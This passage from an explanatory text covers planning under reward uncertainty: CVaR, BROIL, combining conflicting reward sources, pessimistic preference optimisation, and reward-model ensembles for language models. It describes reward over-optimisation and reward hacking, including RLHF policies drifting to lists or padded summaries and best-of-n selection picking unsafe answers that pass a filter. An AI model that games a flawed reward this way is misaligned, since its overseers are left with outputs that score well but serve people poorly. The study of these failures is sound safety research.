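| Q | 4 + 2a | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P overtakes R when a exceeds 0.4. Q beats P when a is below 0.25, but R beats Q for every a below 1.

With the linked hazards, each crossing scores −10 + 5a and the coin toss scores −5 for every a. The options tie at a = 1, and the coin toss scores higher for any a below 1.

CVaR can also get the robot moving again. On the map where a strip of unseen terrain lies across every route, plan P was worth 11 with a probability of 99% and −38 with a probability of 1%. In the worst 5% of cases, the plan is worth −38 one fifth of the time and 11 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2. That is better than staying put, so the robot sets off.

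An older measure, value at risk, uses only the value at the boundary of the worst cases. On the first new map, 10% of P's possible values lie below 4, so P's value at risk is 4. It would still be 4 if the worst 5% of cases had u = −500, whereas CVaR would drop from 3 to about −242. Value at risk is also much harder to optimise, because finding the best policy for it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

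Papers state the CVaR level in two ways. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use α = 1 − a, so a level of 0.95 means the worst 5%. Other papers state the worst fraction directly, which would be 0.05 in this case.

### Balancing the average against the tail

A rule that considers only the worst 5% of cases ignores what happens in the other 95%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore combine the two criteria. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

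λ × E[V_π(r)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_a[V_π(r)],

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives posterior-mean planning and λ = 0 considers only the tail. With a = 0.05, plan P has a mean of 12 and a tail of 2.5, so the robot prefers it to R once λ exceeds about 0.37.

The method turns this into a linear programme by using another expression for CVaR:

CVaR_a[V] = max over σ of [ σ − (1/a) × E[max(σ − V, 0)] ].

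The best σ is the boundary of the worst cases, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. For plan P and a = 0.1, the boundary is 4 and the average shortfall within the worst tenth is 1, so the result is 4 − 1 = 3, as before.

Now take N sampled rewards r_i with probabilities p_i, and let d be the policy's occupancy, this time without scaling its entries to add up to 1, so that r_i·d is the policy's value under r_i. The programme is to

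maximise λ Σ p_i (r_i·d) + (1 − λ) × (σ − (1/a) Σ p_i z_i)

subject to z_i ≥ σ − r_i·d and z_i ≥ 0 for every i,

together with the linear constraints that make d the occupancy of some policy. Each z_i is the shortfall under one reward. Dividing each entry of d by the total for its state gives the policy, which may be random.

Once they had the posterior, Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. Computing the posterior can take much longer, because the usual sampling method requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward.

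They also offer a version that measures the agent against the demonstrator, by replacing r_i·d with

r_i·d − w_i·φ_E,

where φ_E lists the demonstrator's average feature counts and w_i the weights behind r_i. As with the reference points under maximin, this can change the choice, but only if λ is below 1.

In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, a single demonstration on a grid of white and red cells suggested that white was better than red, but not by how much. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used the worst 5%. The posterior-mean policy took a short cut through red cells. With λ = 0, the version measured against the demonstrator avoided red, but the plain version still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also have negative rewards and a longer route would cross more of them. An agent that is cautious about total reward therefore doesn't always avoid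 unfamiliar states.

In another experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing was cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. The posterior-mean policy never replaced parts, while the policy optimized for the worst 1% always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two before it.

BROIL did better than maximum entropy and a worst-case imitation method on both the average and the tail. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same sampled rewards that BROIL optimised, so BROIL was bound to do at least as well. The comparison doesn't show how the policies would perform under a person's true reward.

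### Does caution about the tail pay?

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous movement and unknown dynamics. Their algorithm improves a policy gradually and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy currently does worst. With λ = 0.15 and a = 0.1, a reward in the worst tenth has a weight of 0.15 + 0.85/0.1 = 8.65, and every other reward has a weight of 0.15.

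One of their tests closely resembles the robot's problem. A simulated arm learned to reach a target from five comparisons between demonstrations. None of the demonstrations entered a certain region or contained any information about it, so the posterior left the region's weight anywhere between −1 and 1. The mean reward happened to give it a positive weight. In a test where the region sometimes lay between the arm and its target, the posterior-mean agent spent an average of 13.5 of 200 steps there, while the cautious agent spent 1.7. The cautious agent also spent slightly longer at the target, 102.0 steps against 94.5, but this difference is tiny compared with the variation between episodes.

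In a test with a rubbish-collecting robot, the cautious agent picked up 8.4 pieces on average and the posterior-mean agent 1.6. The posterior mean rewarded staying in the safe area about as much as picking up rubbish, so its agent had little incentive to collect any. Javed and colleagues report this result for the best λ they tried, which favors the method. The algorithm also became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases, which could not happen if training had found the best policy for each setting.

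A more recent test makes the benefit look smaller. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids and gave the learner five five-step demonstrations in each. They computed one posterior with a slow sampling method, used as the reference, and another with their own faster approximation. For each posterior, they planned either for the mean or for the worst tenth. A score of 0 is what a random policy earns under the true reward, and 100 is the best possible. The last two columns evaluate every policy under the reference posterior, where scores can exceed 100.

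| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Reference posterior, worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation, worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy under the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With the reference posterior, caution lowered the average by 4.4 points and improved the tail by 2.2, and the true score hardly changed. With the approximation, caution lowered the average by 16.8 points and improved the tail by only 0.7. A cautious planner relies on the tail, where Bajgar and colleagues suggest their approximation is less accurate than at the centre.

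The bottom row shows what an uncertain agent gives up. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the truly best policy crossed cells that were risky under the posterior, so an agent that maximised the worst-tenth score would prefer almost any other policy in the table.

### When two sources disagree

A posterior can assign high probability to the wrong reward function, because it depends on the same models of the chooser that Skalse and Abate found very sensitive to small errors. The designer may notice such an error only when a second source of evidence contradicts the first.

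Suppose one source puts the robot's grass weight at −6 and another at −2, each with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods and gives a weight of −4 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The combined estimate is more certain than either source's, yet it centers on a value that is extremely unlikely according to both. At least one source must be less accurate than its stated uncertainty implies, so the robot should become less certain.

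Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, look for a better way to combine two conflicting reward functions. They assume that the agent maximises expected reward and can learn more later, so it also needs to keep its options open. They want the combined distribution to have four properties:

- It gives some probability to every combination of the two sources' weights, in case each source is wrong about different features.
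- It includes the trade-offs in between. If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, an assistant should consider that she may want one of medium price and length.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution lead to it too.
- The behaviour favoured by each source is about equally likely.

Their method, multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It picks a random proportion b and simulates a set of runs, with a share b coming from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this gives a distribution over rewards.

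Planning with any reward from that distribution produces feature counts that are a mixture of the two sources' feature counts. A policy's true value is linear in its feature counts, so the result is never worse than following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee applies to an agent that follows one sampled reward, using the same partly random planner, in the environment where the method simulated the runs. It does not cover an agent that plans with the average of the sampled rewards.

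Even with this guarantee, MIRD can leave out the best plan. Suppose the first source gives g = −2 and u = −10, which makes Q the best plan on the robot's new map, and the second gives g = −6 and u = 0, which makes P the best. MIRD considers only P, Q and mixtures of them. If the first source's value for u and the second's value for g are correct, the best plan is R, which MIRD misses. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents that follow every combination of the two sources' weights, so it includes R.

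Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off in a toy kitchen. Flour can become dough or pasta, dough can become cake or toast, and no step can be undone. One source gives 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other does the reverse, and both give 1 point for pasta. The planner penalises actions that would make it harder to pursue any of the sampled rewards later.

With MIRD, the agent makes dough, because both sources lead to either cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour alone, because both high scores might be wrong and pasta might be best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call each outcome the desired one, depending on which property the designer wants, so the experiment can't show which method is better. Making dough is more useful if the sources are right about what they agree on; otherwise, keeping the flour is safer.

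A simpler method, which treats each source as the true reward plus bell-shaped noise, was too cautious even when the sources agreed. Both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1, but the assumed noise left about a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent didn't bake one.

### The prior decides the tail

Unseen terrain creates the same difficulty. The posterior for u is still the prior, so P's tail depends entirely on what the designer assumed. Only that assumption changes in the following table. R is always worth 6, and Q's tail stays below 6.

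| Prior for u | P on average | P in the worst tenth | Robot takes P if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from −10 to 10 | 12 | 3 | a > 0.40 |
| From −10 to 10, triangular with its peak at 0 | 12 | 5.0 | a > 0.18 |
| Even from −5 to 5 | 12 | 7.5 | always |
| Even from −20 to 20 | 12 | −6 | a > 0.70 |
| 95% even from −10 to 10, 5% at −50 | 9.5 | −17.7 | a > 0.74 |

All five priors fit the owner's choices equally well. The first two have the same bounds, so maximin treats them alike, but a designer who uses the worst 20% gets R from the first and P from the second. Under maximin she had to guess only the bounds on u, but now she has to guess the whole distribution and choose a value for a.

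Some methods implicitly assume a limit on how bad an unseen feature can be. Brown and colleagues, for example, scale every sampled weight vector to length 1, which fixes the scale of the reward but also means that no unseen feature can have a weight below −1, however dangerous it is.

More data of the same kind don't help with this problem, which econometricians have studied in models where even unlimited data only narrow a quantity down to a set. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that the posterior eventually concentrates on that set, but its shape inside the set can still depend on the prior. *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (2024) notes that the effect of such a prior need not diminish, because the data never update it.

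CVaR offers some protection against a wrong prior. It equals the lowest average value across all distributions that make no reward more than 1/a times as likely as the posterior does. With a = 0.05, the designer is safe if she has underestimated the probability of a bad reward by a factor of up to 20. On the map with the strip, staying put becomes better on average once the chance of u = −50 reaches about 22%. CVaR can raise her estimate of 1% to at most 20%, so the robot goes. If she had estimated 2%, CVaR could raise it to 40%, and the robot would stay at home. But 20 times zero is zero, so CVaR gives no protection against a reward that the prior rules out.

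The method is therefore most useful when the prior rests on separate evidence, such as records of how often unfamiliar terrain has damaged other robots. Maximin would not use those records unless they changed the bounds. If the prior is only the designer's guess, the rule's threshold looks precise but adds little to that guess.

She can also decline to choose a single prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes an approach by the econometricians Giacomini and Kitagawa, which uses one prior for what the data can determine and every possible prior for what they cannot. This produces a range of posterior means. According to *SVARs with breaks* (2024), as data accumulate, the range converges to the smallest interval, or convex set, containing all the values that fit. For plan P, that interval is 2 to 22. If she chooses the plan whose range has the highest lower end, she is using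 maximin again.

She could limit the pessimism to u by trusting one prior for g while allowing every prior for u between −10 and 10. Further choices on familiar ground could test the prior for g. If it spreads g evenly between −6 and −2, Q averages 6 and ties with R, while P's average could be as low as 2. The robot would still avoid the unseen terrain but no longer have a reason to prefer R's long detour to crossing one cell of grass.

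## Pessimism with learned reward models

A designer can score a delivery route by counting steps and grass cells, but nobody has a short list of features that make an answer helpful. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

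Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, and the fit inherits any flaw in that model, such as choices that reflect limited attention more than quality. If m is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is

ln(1 + exp(−m)),

which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

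Developers then use the scores to get better answers. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they change the language model itself, which is now the policy π, and penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r] − β × KL(π, π_ref).

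The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the policy gives, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n sampling also diverges from the reference model, with a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 3.2 for 64 samples and 8.4 for 12,500.

Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A harder search finds more overrated answers. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the true quality first improves and then declines. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe how Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this measurable. A much larger "gold" reward model, used in place of people, labels the comparisons that train the smaller reward models and later scores the answers that those models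 rate highly.

### Same accuracy, different answers

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models differ when they fit the data equally well. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then trained each model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

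The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their average accuracy at predicting which summary of a Reddit post people preferred was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But at every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave different answers the top score out of 16 more than half the time. The answers that one reward model scored highest also scored much lower under models from other pretraining runs. RLHF made the rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

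The 25 reward models are like 25 reward functions from the robot owner's consistent set. They score answers similarly where there are comparisons but differently where there are few, and optimisation moves the policy towards the answers they score differently.

### The tie-break that training makes by itself

A developer who trains one reward model chooses one of the many reward functions that fit the same observed choices, without stating a rule for choosing. Which one she gets depends on the random seed, the pretrained weights, how long she trains, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

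Suppose a program has to learn the robot owner's step weight too. Write s for each step, g for each grass cell and u for each unseen cell. The margins of her two choices are

m₁ = 4s − 2g and m₂ = −6s + g.

Both margins are positive when s = −1 and g = −4, so the comparisons are separable, meaning that some set of weights gives every comparison a positive margin. Doubling these weights doubles both margins and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

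Their direction converges, however. Once the margins are large, the loss is close to exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂), and the smaller margin accounts for most of it. Among weights of a given length, the loss is therefore lowest when the smaller margin is as large as possible. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, slowly approaches the same direction. In this example, the penalty for a grass cell approaches that of 10/3 steps, which is also the value the largest-margin rule gives when it maximises the smaller margin.

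The weight u appears in neither margin, so it stays where it started. What changes is its value in steps. Suppose u starts at −5 and the ratio of g to s has settled:

| Cost of a step | Average loss | P | Q | R | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | −9 | −6.7 | −7 | Q |
| 2 | 0.005 | −21 | −26.7 | −28 | P |

The table leaves out the goal, which every plan reaches. Both rows fit the owner's choices perfectly. Longer training alone moves the robot onto the unseen terrain, because the penalty for an unseen cell falls from the equivalent of ten steps to two and a half. Training lengthens the weight vector, but only the weights that the comparisons test grow, whereas the explicit largest-norm rule would also push u to one of its limits.

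Weight decay stops the growth at a finite length. Like the size penalties in the explicit tie-break rules, it also pulls u to zero, and the robot again takes plan P.

Human choices are noisier than this. Coste and colleagues put the usual agreement between annotators at 60–75%. Contradictory answers about the same pair keep the margin for that pair finite, but most pairs appear only once in a dataset, so a large network may still fit every recorded choice, including mistakes. A network's features also change during training, so the exact result about the largest margin does not directly apply.

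### Why the scale matters

Doubling every score changes neither a reward model's accuracy nor the winner in best-of-n sampling. It does change RLHF, because the KL penalty stays the same. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

Suppose the reference model gives a flawed answer 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 2 points above the rest. With β = 1, the flawed answer's probability under the new policy depends on the scale as follows.

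| All scores multiplied by | Lead of the flawed answer | Its share after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 96.8% |

The three reward models rank all answers identically. A reward model with larger weights therefore makes the policy less cautious, not more. A developer can rescale the scores to have a standard spread on familiar answers, but that doesn't limit how far an unfamiliar answer's score can fall outside that spread.

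The same problem can be worse in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

and the method puts this expression into the comparison loss. If one answer beat another every time people compared them, the loss keeps falling as the ratio between their probabilities grows. Training then pushes the loser's probability towards zero relative to the winner's for any β, so the penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference model on that pair.

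Pessimistic preference optimisation tries to prevent such overconfidence. It keeps a set of rewards that fit the comparisons and optimises the policy for whichever of them gives it the lowest score. With a linear reward, this worst case has an exact formula.

### A pessimistic estimate for linear rewards

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that an answer's reward is θ·φ, where φ lists d known features and θ lists their unknown weights. They also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that φ has length at most L, and that the true weights θ* have length at most B. They first find θ̂, the weights of length at most B that make the recorded choices most likely.

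To see how far θ̂ may be from the truth, let x_i be the difference in features between the two answers in comparison i, and let

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

If the weights are off by e, then eᵀΣe is the average squared error in the predicted score differences across the recorded comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy

(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ* − θ̂) ≤ f²,

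with f = C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB² ).

C is a constant, λ is a small positive number, and κ measures how much a choice reveals about the size of a difference. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions that the comparisons tested more often.

The next step is to find a policy's lowest value over the ellipsoid. Let z be the policy's average features minus a fixed reference vector v. Any θ in the ellipsoid equals θ̂ minus (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) times some vector of length at most f. The worst choice of that vector points in the same direction as (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) z, so the lowest value is

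z·θ̂ − f √( zᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ z ).

The pessimistic policy is the one for which this is highest. (The formula ignores the bound B on the length of θ, so it may be slightly too low.)

Suppose that the two options differed by one unit of a first feature in 990 of 1,000 comparisons, and by one unit of a second feature in the other 10. If λ is negligible, a policy's penalty is about f for each unit of the first feature and 10f for each unit of the second. For a feature that never differed within a pair, the penalty is f/√λ per unit. With the λ that Zhu and colleagues suggest, this equals √2 × C × B, however many comparisons there are. The assumed bound on the weights therefore determines this penalty, much as the lower limit on u did for the robot. Suppose the robot compares plan P with plan R, and each step lowers the reward by 1. P takes six fewer steps than R but crosses one unseen cell. With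 an estimate of u = 0, the robot chooses P over R only if the penalty for that cell is below 6.

Another drawback of a generous B is that it makes κ small. In the proof, κ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)). (The printed lemma has LB in place of 2LB, but two scores can differ by as much as 2LB.) The value of 1/κ is about 9.5 when LB is 1 and about 22,000 when LB is 5, because people who almost always choose the better answer provide little information about how much better it is.

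### What the guarantee needs

Zhu and colleagues' main theorem bounds the loss compared with the best policy, π*. The loss is the sum of three gaps:

- the true value of π* minus its pessimistic value;
- the pessimistic value of π* minus that of the chosen policy;
- the pessimistic value of the chosen policy minus its true value.

The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so the middle gap is at most zero. If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, no pessimistic value exceeds the true one, so the last gap is at most zero too. Only the error for π* remains, and it is at most

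2f √( z*ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ z* ),

where z* is the vector z for π*. The comparisons therefore have to cover the features of the best policy, but they don't have to cover every policy that looks attractive by mistake. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π*. If the best policy is poorly covered, the pessimistic one still does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

The reference vector v matters because comparisons reveal only differences between answers. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so every comparison tests only the second feature. If v is zero, both answers have a huge penalty for the first feature, although that feature cannot affect the choice between them. If v is (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the penalty is at most f. As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting v to the most common feature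 vector in the data.

They also say that subtracting v does not change the resulting policy. That is true when planning with a single reward, but not with the pessimistic rule. For example, let f = 0.3, λ = 0.01 and the estimated weight of the second feature be 0.2. With v = 0, the two penalties are 3.01 and 3.00, so the first answer scores higher by almost 0.2. With v = (1, 0), the first answer scores 0.2 − 0.30 = −0.10 and the second scores 0, so the rule picks the second. The reference vector v plays the same role as the reference point in maximin, and setting it to the most common features favours staying close to existing behaviour.

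### Where the plain estimate fails

Zhu and colleagues prove that planning with θ̂ alone can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. Their example has four possible answers, and the two features that matter have weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Pessimistic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about f√n |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | about f√n |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
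| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about f |

People compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ in the other. In that last comparison, they mistakenly choose a₂ with a probability of about 27%. If they do, the estimated weight of the first feature is usually positive, so a₁ or a₂ looks best. Choosing either loses at least 1 point compared with a₄. The average loss is more than 0.1 for every n.

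The radius f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the penalty for a₄ disappears as comparisons accumulate, while the penalty for a₁ and a₂ does not. A pessimistic choice rule therefore avoids those two actions, and its loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. The plain estimate fails in this example because the comparison that matters happens only once, however large the dataset grows. If each pair received a fixed share of the comparisons, the plain estimate would eventually be right as well. The example therefore shows a failure caused by poor coverage, not a general flaw of maximum likelihood.

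The method is difficult to apply to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that more data do not remove, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a network. They suggest that penalties for moving away from the original model work as a substitute, because these keep the policy near answers that the data cover. Eisenstein and colleagues also object that sets like this ellipsoid account for the limited number of comparisons but take the features as given. In their experiments, much of the variation came from pretraining, which produces the features.

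### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble avoids the need for a formula. The developer trains several reward models with different seeds and treats them as a sample from the rewards that fit. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining k scores for an answer:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum of the scores;
- the mean minus η times the variance, where η sets the strength of the penalty.

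The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with η = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The mean puts A above B even though one reward model scores A very low. The variance penalty counts against unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones, so it puts B above C even though no reward model scores C lower than B. It also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling them all doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Averaging only the lowest few scores, as in conditional value at risk, would not put B above C.

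Taking the minimum score across reward models requires the models to share a zero point. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt changes none of that model's comparisons, but it can change which answer has the highest minimum. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 5 and 6. The minimum scores are 1 and 0, so the first answer wins. Subtracting 6 from the second model's scores gives −1 and 0. The minimum scores are then −1 and 0, so the second answer wins. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

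The minimum also differs slightly from maximin because it uses the worst reward model separately for each answer, much as the per-step planner in inverse reward design used the worst reward separately for each cell. It can therefore give a policy a lower value than any single reward model in the ensemble would.

In their 2023 experiments, Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. The reward models in their ensembles had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and used the same 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. The researchers ran some experiments with clean labels and others with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between people.

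With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles scored up to about 30% higher on the gold reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher (70% in the paper's abstract) when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

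In RLHF, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably. This suggests that the ensemble and the KL penalty complement each other. The KL penalty discourages every change in behaviour equally, while the ensemble mainly discourages changes on which its members' scores differ.

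### Errors that all members share

An ensemble protects only against errors that some of its members don't make. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from their 25 reward models, either from five pretraining runs or from one run with five different seeds for the later training. They used the largest reward models to select summaries by best-of-n sampling, and a bigger reward model judged whether each selected summary beat one from the starting model. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with the mean score of ensembles from one pretraining run, and 90% with the mean score of ensembles from five runs. The differences between rules for combining scores were generally small, but taking the minimum was worse overall than the alternatives.

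After RLHF, the ensembles still failed in ways that anyone reading the outputs could see:

- When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human comparisons, whether preferred or rejected.
- Summaries trained on human preferences became twice as long and copied more from the original post. The longest series of characters that appeared in the same order in both, with gaps allowed, doubled too.
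- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

In each case, the individual reward models pushed the policy in the same direction, so combining them did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate the same way. In the robot example, five reward models that all start with u = 0 would give plan P nearly identical scores, so the variance penalty would treat the unseen terrain as safe.

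The two studies disagree about how much ensembles help, and their designs may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues measured success with the same gold reward model that had labelled the training data. If that model also overrated long answers, longer answers would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and added a second judge, a language model that had not trained on those comparisons. They found more over-optimisation with this judge than with the first. Their less optimistic conclusion is therefore safer to rely on, although both studies used small models by today's standards and neither had people judge the final answers.

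Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles take extra memory and computation, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that a developer can add to a single trained reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other options, such as several output layers on one shared network, small trainable add-ons to a frozen network (LoRA), and averaging the parameters of several reward models. According to that survey, ensembles of LoRA add-ons resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that the LoRA and averaging methods they cite vary only the last stage of training. These methods save resources by sharing the part of the model that gave Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles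 their most useful diversity.

### Selecting among samples

Best-of-n sampling can select an unsafe answer even with an accurate safety filter, although it leaves the language model unchanged. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show how this happens in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In their set-up, a learned filter removes answers that look unsafe, and a learned reward model picks the best of the rest. They call it safety hacking when the selected answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

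Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of being an unsafe answer that passes the filter and scores higher than any safe answer. The selected answer is unsafe if at least one such answer is drawn, which has a probability of 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. More generally, Wachi and colleagues assume independent samples for a fixed prompt and let a score threshold vary with the number of samples. If the expected number of safe answers above the threshold tends to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit, the probability of selecting an unsafe answer tends to 1.

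A filter and reward model that are accurate on average can still lead to an unsafe choice. For any small ε, Wachi and colleagues construct a case where a share ε of answers are unsafe but pass the filter. The typical error of both the filter and the reward model is proportional to √ε, but drawing a number of samples proportional to 1/ε makes an unsafe choice almost certain. If ε is 0.1%, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of an unsafe choice.

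Their remedy limits how far selection can depart from the answers that pass the filter. It cuts off extreme scores and then gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − t)/β).

Here π_ref is the distribution of answers that pass the filter, β again controls the caution, and t makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises the average score minus a penalty for its χ² distance from π_ref, the measure of departure that also appears in the robust method for correlated proxies. If the share of unsafe answers in π_ref is q, any policy at a distance of χ² changes that share by at most

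√( χ² × q(1 − q) ).

With q = 1% and χ² = 1, the unsafe share is at most about 11%, however many samples there are. It can be far lower, as the next table shows for scores of 0 and 1 with many samples.

| Selection | Unsafe share if unsafe answers score 1 and others 0 | Unsafe share if unsafe answers score 0 and others 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 1% | 1% |
| Weighted, β = 10 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
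| Weighted, β = 1 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| Best of 100 | 63% | practically 0 |

The right-hand column shows that if the reward model scores unsafe answers low, choosing the highest-scoring answer removes them almost completely, while a cautious rule lets some through. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is therefore not safer for every reward model and cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has already admitted. In experiments on toy problems and language models, they separate the chance that a sample contains an unsafe answer from the chance that such an answer outscores every safe one. The latter chance increased with the number of samples and drove the rise in unsafe choices.

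Robot simulations show a milder version of the problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, a simulator predicted the results of up to 75 candidate movements, and the robot made the one with the highest predicted score. Khattar and colleagues deliberately added errors to the simulator, so these results concern flawed predictions, not a reward model trained on comparisons.

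Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed simulator and to 49.8% with a perfect one. But in one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, while safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups because they showed the effect strongly, so these figures don't measure how common it is.

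A variant chose at random among the candidates, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. With the best setting tested, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one type of simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another. It made little difference for a third type. No setting was best for every type of error, so a designer who doesn't know how her simulator is wrong can't be sure how cautious to be.

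Theory about much more capable agents also supports limiting the search. Marklund and colleagues count a network fitted to people's choices as one kind of proxy reward. Under their conditions, constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. A KL penalty or a small number of samples also limits optimisation, but neither necessarily limits what an agent can bring about with a single well-chosen action.

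### One policy for a whole class of rewards

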